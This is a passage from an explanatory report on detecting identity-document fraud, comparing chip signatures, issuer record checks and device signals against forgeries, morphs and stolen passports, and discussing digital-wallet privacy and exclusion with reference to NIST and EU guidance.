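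An attacker can also trick the holder into presenting her own credentials. NIST gives the example of someone who hands identity evidence to an attacker posing as a potential employer. An advertisement for a flat, like the one in the Amsterdam case, could persuade people to present a mobile licence. The signature would be valid, and the holder would have unlocked her own phone. NIST's remedies include notifying the holder at her confirmed address, so that she learns about an account she didn't mean to open.

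Some documents are false from the day the authority issues them. *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, from the industry association Secure Identity Alliance, describes passports obtained with false applications and stolen blank passports. If an applicant submits a morph and the passport office accepts it, the state signs the blended face and every chip reader will confirm the signature. Das and colleagues call compromise at the issuing stage rare but "potentially systemic". A stolen signing key would be the worst case, because a forger could sign any number of passports until states stopped trusting the key.

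Forgers can also exploit digital wallets. The French and German cybersecurity agencies' 2025 paper covers the remote checks that enrol people in the European wallet. Someone who passes such a check with a forged picture could get a genuine credential, which other services would then accept without looking at any picture. NIST guards against this by requiring the issuer of a superior document to have enrolled the holder in an attended process.

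### Issuer records and device signals

An organisation can also check a document's details directly with the issuer. NIST gives the example of a service that compares licence details with the records of US state motor vehicle departments. This check exposes an invented person however good the picture is. It can also show that the authority has since cancelled the document, whereas a signature proves only what the authority certified on the day of issue. NIST recommends a revocation check for signed documents where one is available.

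Device checks look for signs that applications come from the same source. NIST suggests recognising a phone by its hardware and software, tracking how often applications come from it, and checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device. These signals can't identify anyone, but they make retries harder. NIST also requires organisations to keep rejected applicants from learning which of their details matched official records, because fraudsters use this information to correct stolen data.

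| Fraud | Chip signature | Issuer's records | Device and linked applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person, forged passport | Stops it | Stop it | Stop it only if the forger reuses a phone or template |
| Real person's data, forger's portrait | Stops it | Stop it only if they include the photograph | Same |
| Stolen passport, similar face | Passes | Stop it only if the owner has reported the theft | Stop it only if the thief reuses a phone |
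| Genuine passport with a morph | Passes | Usually pass, because the records hold the morph | Usually pass |

Device signals can miss most of a batch of forgeries, as they did among Persona's Canadian documents.

### If photographs remain an option

Most organisations that read chips will also have to accept photographs, because some customers have a document without a chip, a damaged chip or a phone that can't read one. Forgers will therefore choose to send a photograph. Border officers face a similar problem when they can't read a passport's chip. ICAO advises them to check whether the passport should have one and, if so, to look more closely. A bank that sees only an image can ask for another document, but it can't inspect the passport for damage.

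Chip reading can still improve the photograph check by reducing the number of honest people who go through it. Suppose again that 10,000 people apply to a bank, 100 of them forgers, and that the bank examines photographs with system 6 from the DHS trial. Suppose also that all the forgers send photographs and that chip reading never fails for honest customers.

| Honest applicants who use a chip | Forgeries accepted | Honest people rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
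|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 312 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.9 | 187 | 35% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 62 | 61% |

The number of accepted forgeries is the same in every row. But with fewer honest people in the queue, the bank can more easily set a stricter threshold or have staff review each photograph more carefully. The benefit grows with uptake, which is why the 11% figure for US mobile licences matters.

### Privacy and exclusion

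Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) asks whether the EU can build a digital identity that nobody can trace. Each signature is unique, so two companies that receive the same one can tell that they share a customer. Designers can reduce this risk by giving each wallet a batch of single-use credentials. Companies then can't match signatures with each other, but an issuer that keeps a list of the credentials could still help them identify shared customers.

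Signed data also do more harm in a leak, because anyone can confirm that they are authentic, while people can dismiss a leaked picture of a passport as a fake more and more plausibly. Defenders of digital wallets reply that a wallet reveals less to begin with. Login.gov's users can preview and share only the details a service needs, whereas a customer who photographs her passport shares the whole page.

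Another objection is that if identity checks are easy, they will become common, and websites that now ask for nothing will start asking users to prove who they are. Officials answer that both Login.gov's use of mobile licences and the European wallet are optional, but users have a choice only while services keep a workable alternative.

The alternative also matters to people these systems exclude. NIST lists homeless people, disabled people, older people, disaster victims and people with little access to devices among those who may need help. Its guidelines allow trained staff, called trusted referees, to handle such cases, and another person to vouch for the applicant. They also allow an organisation to post a code to an address confirmed by official records. Posting a code slows mass fraud, but a relative can intercept the letter.

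Photograph checks also exclude people, as the 2024 DHS trial showed, and a chip or wallet could make access easier for many customers who struggle with a camera. Fraudsters can also use any exception made for customers whom a chip or wallet doesn't help. NIST accepts that exceptions carry some risk and suggests that services limit what accounts opened through them can do, or monitor those accounts more closely.
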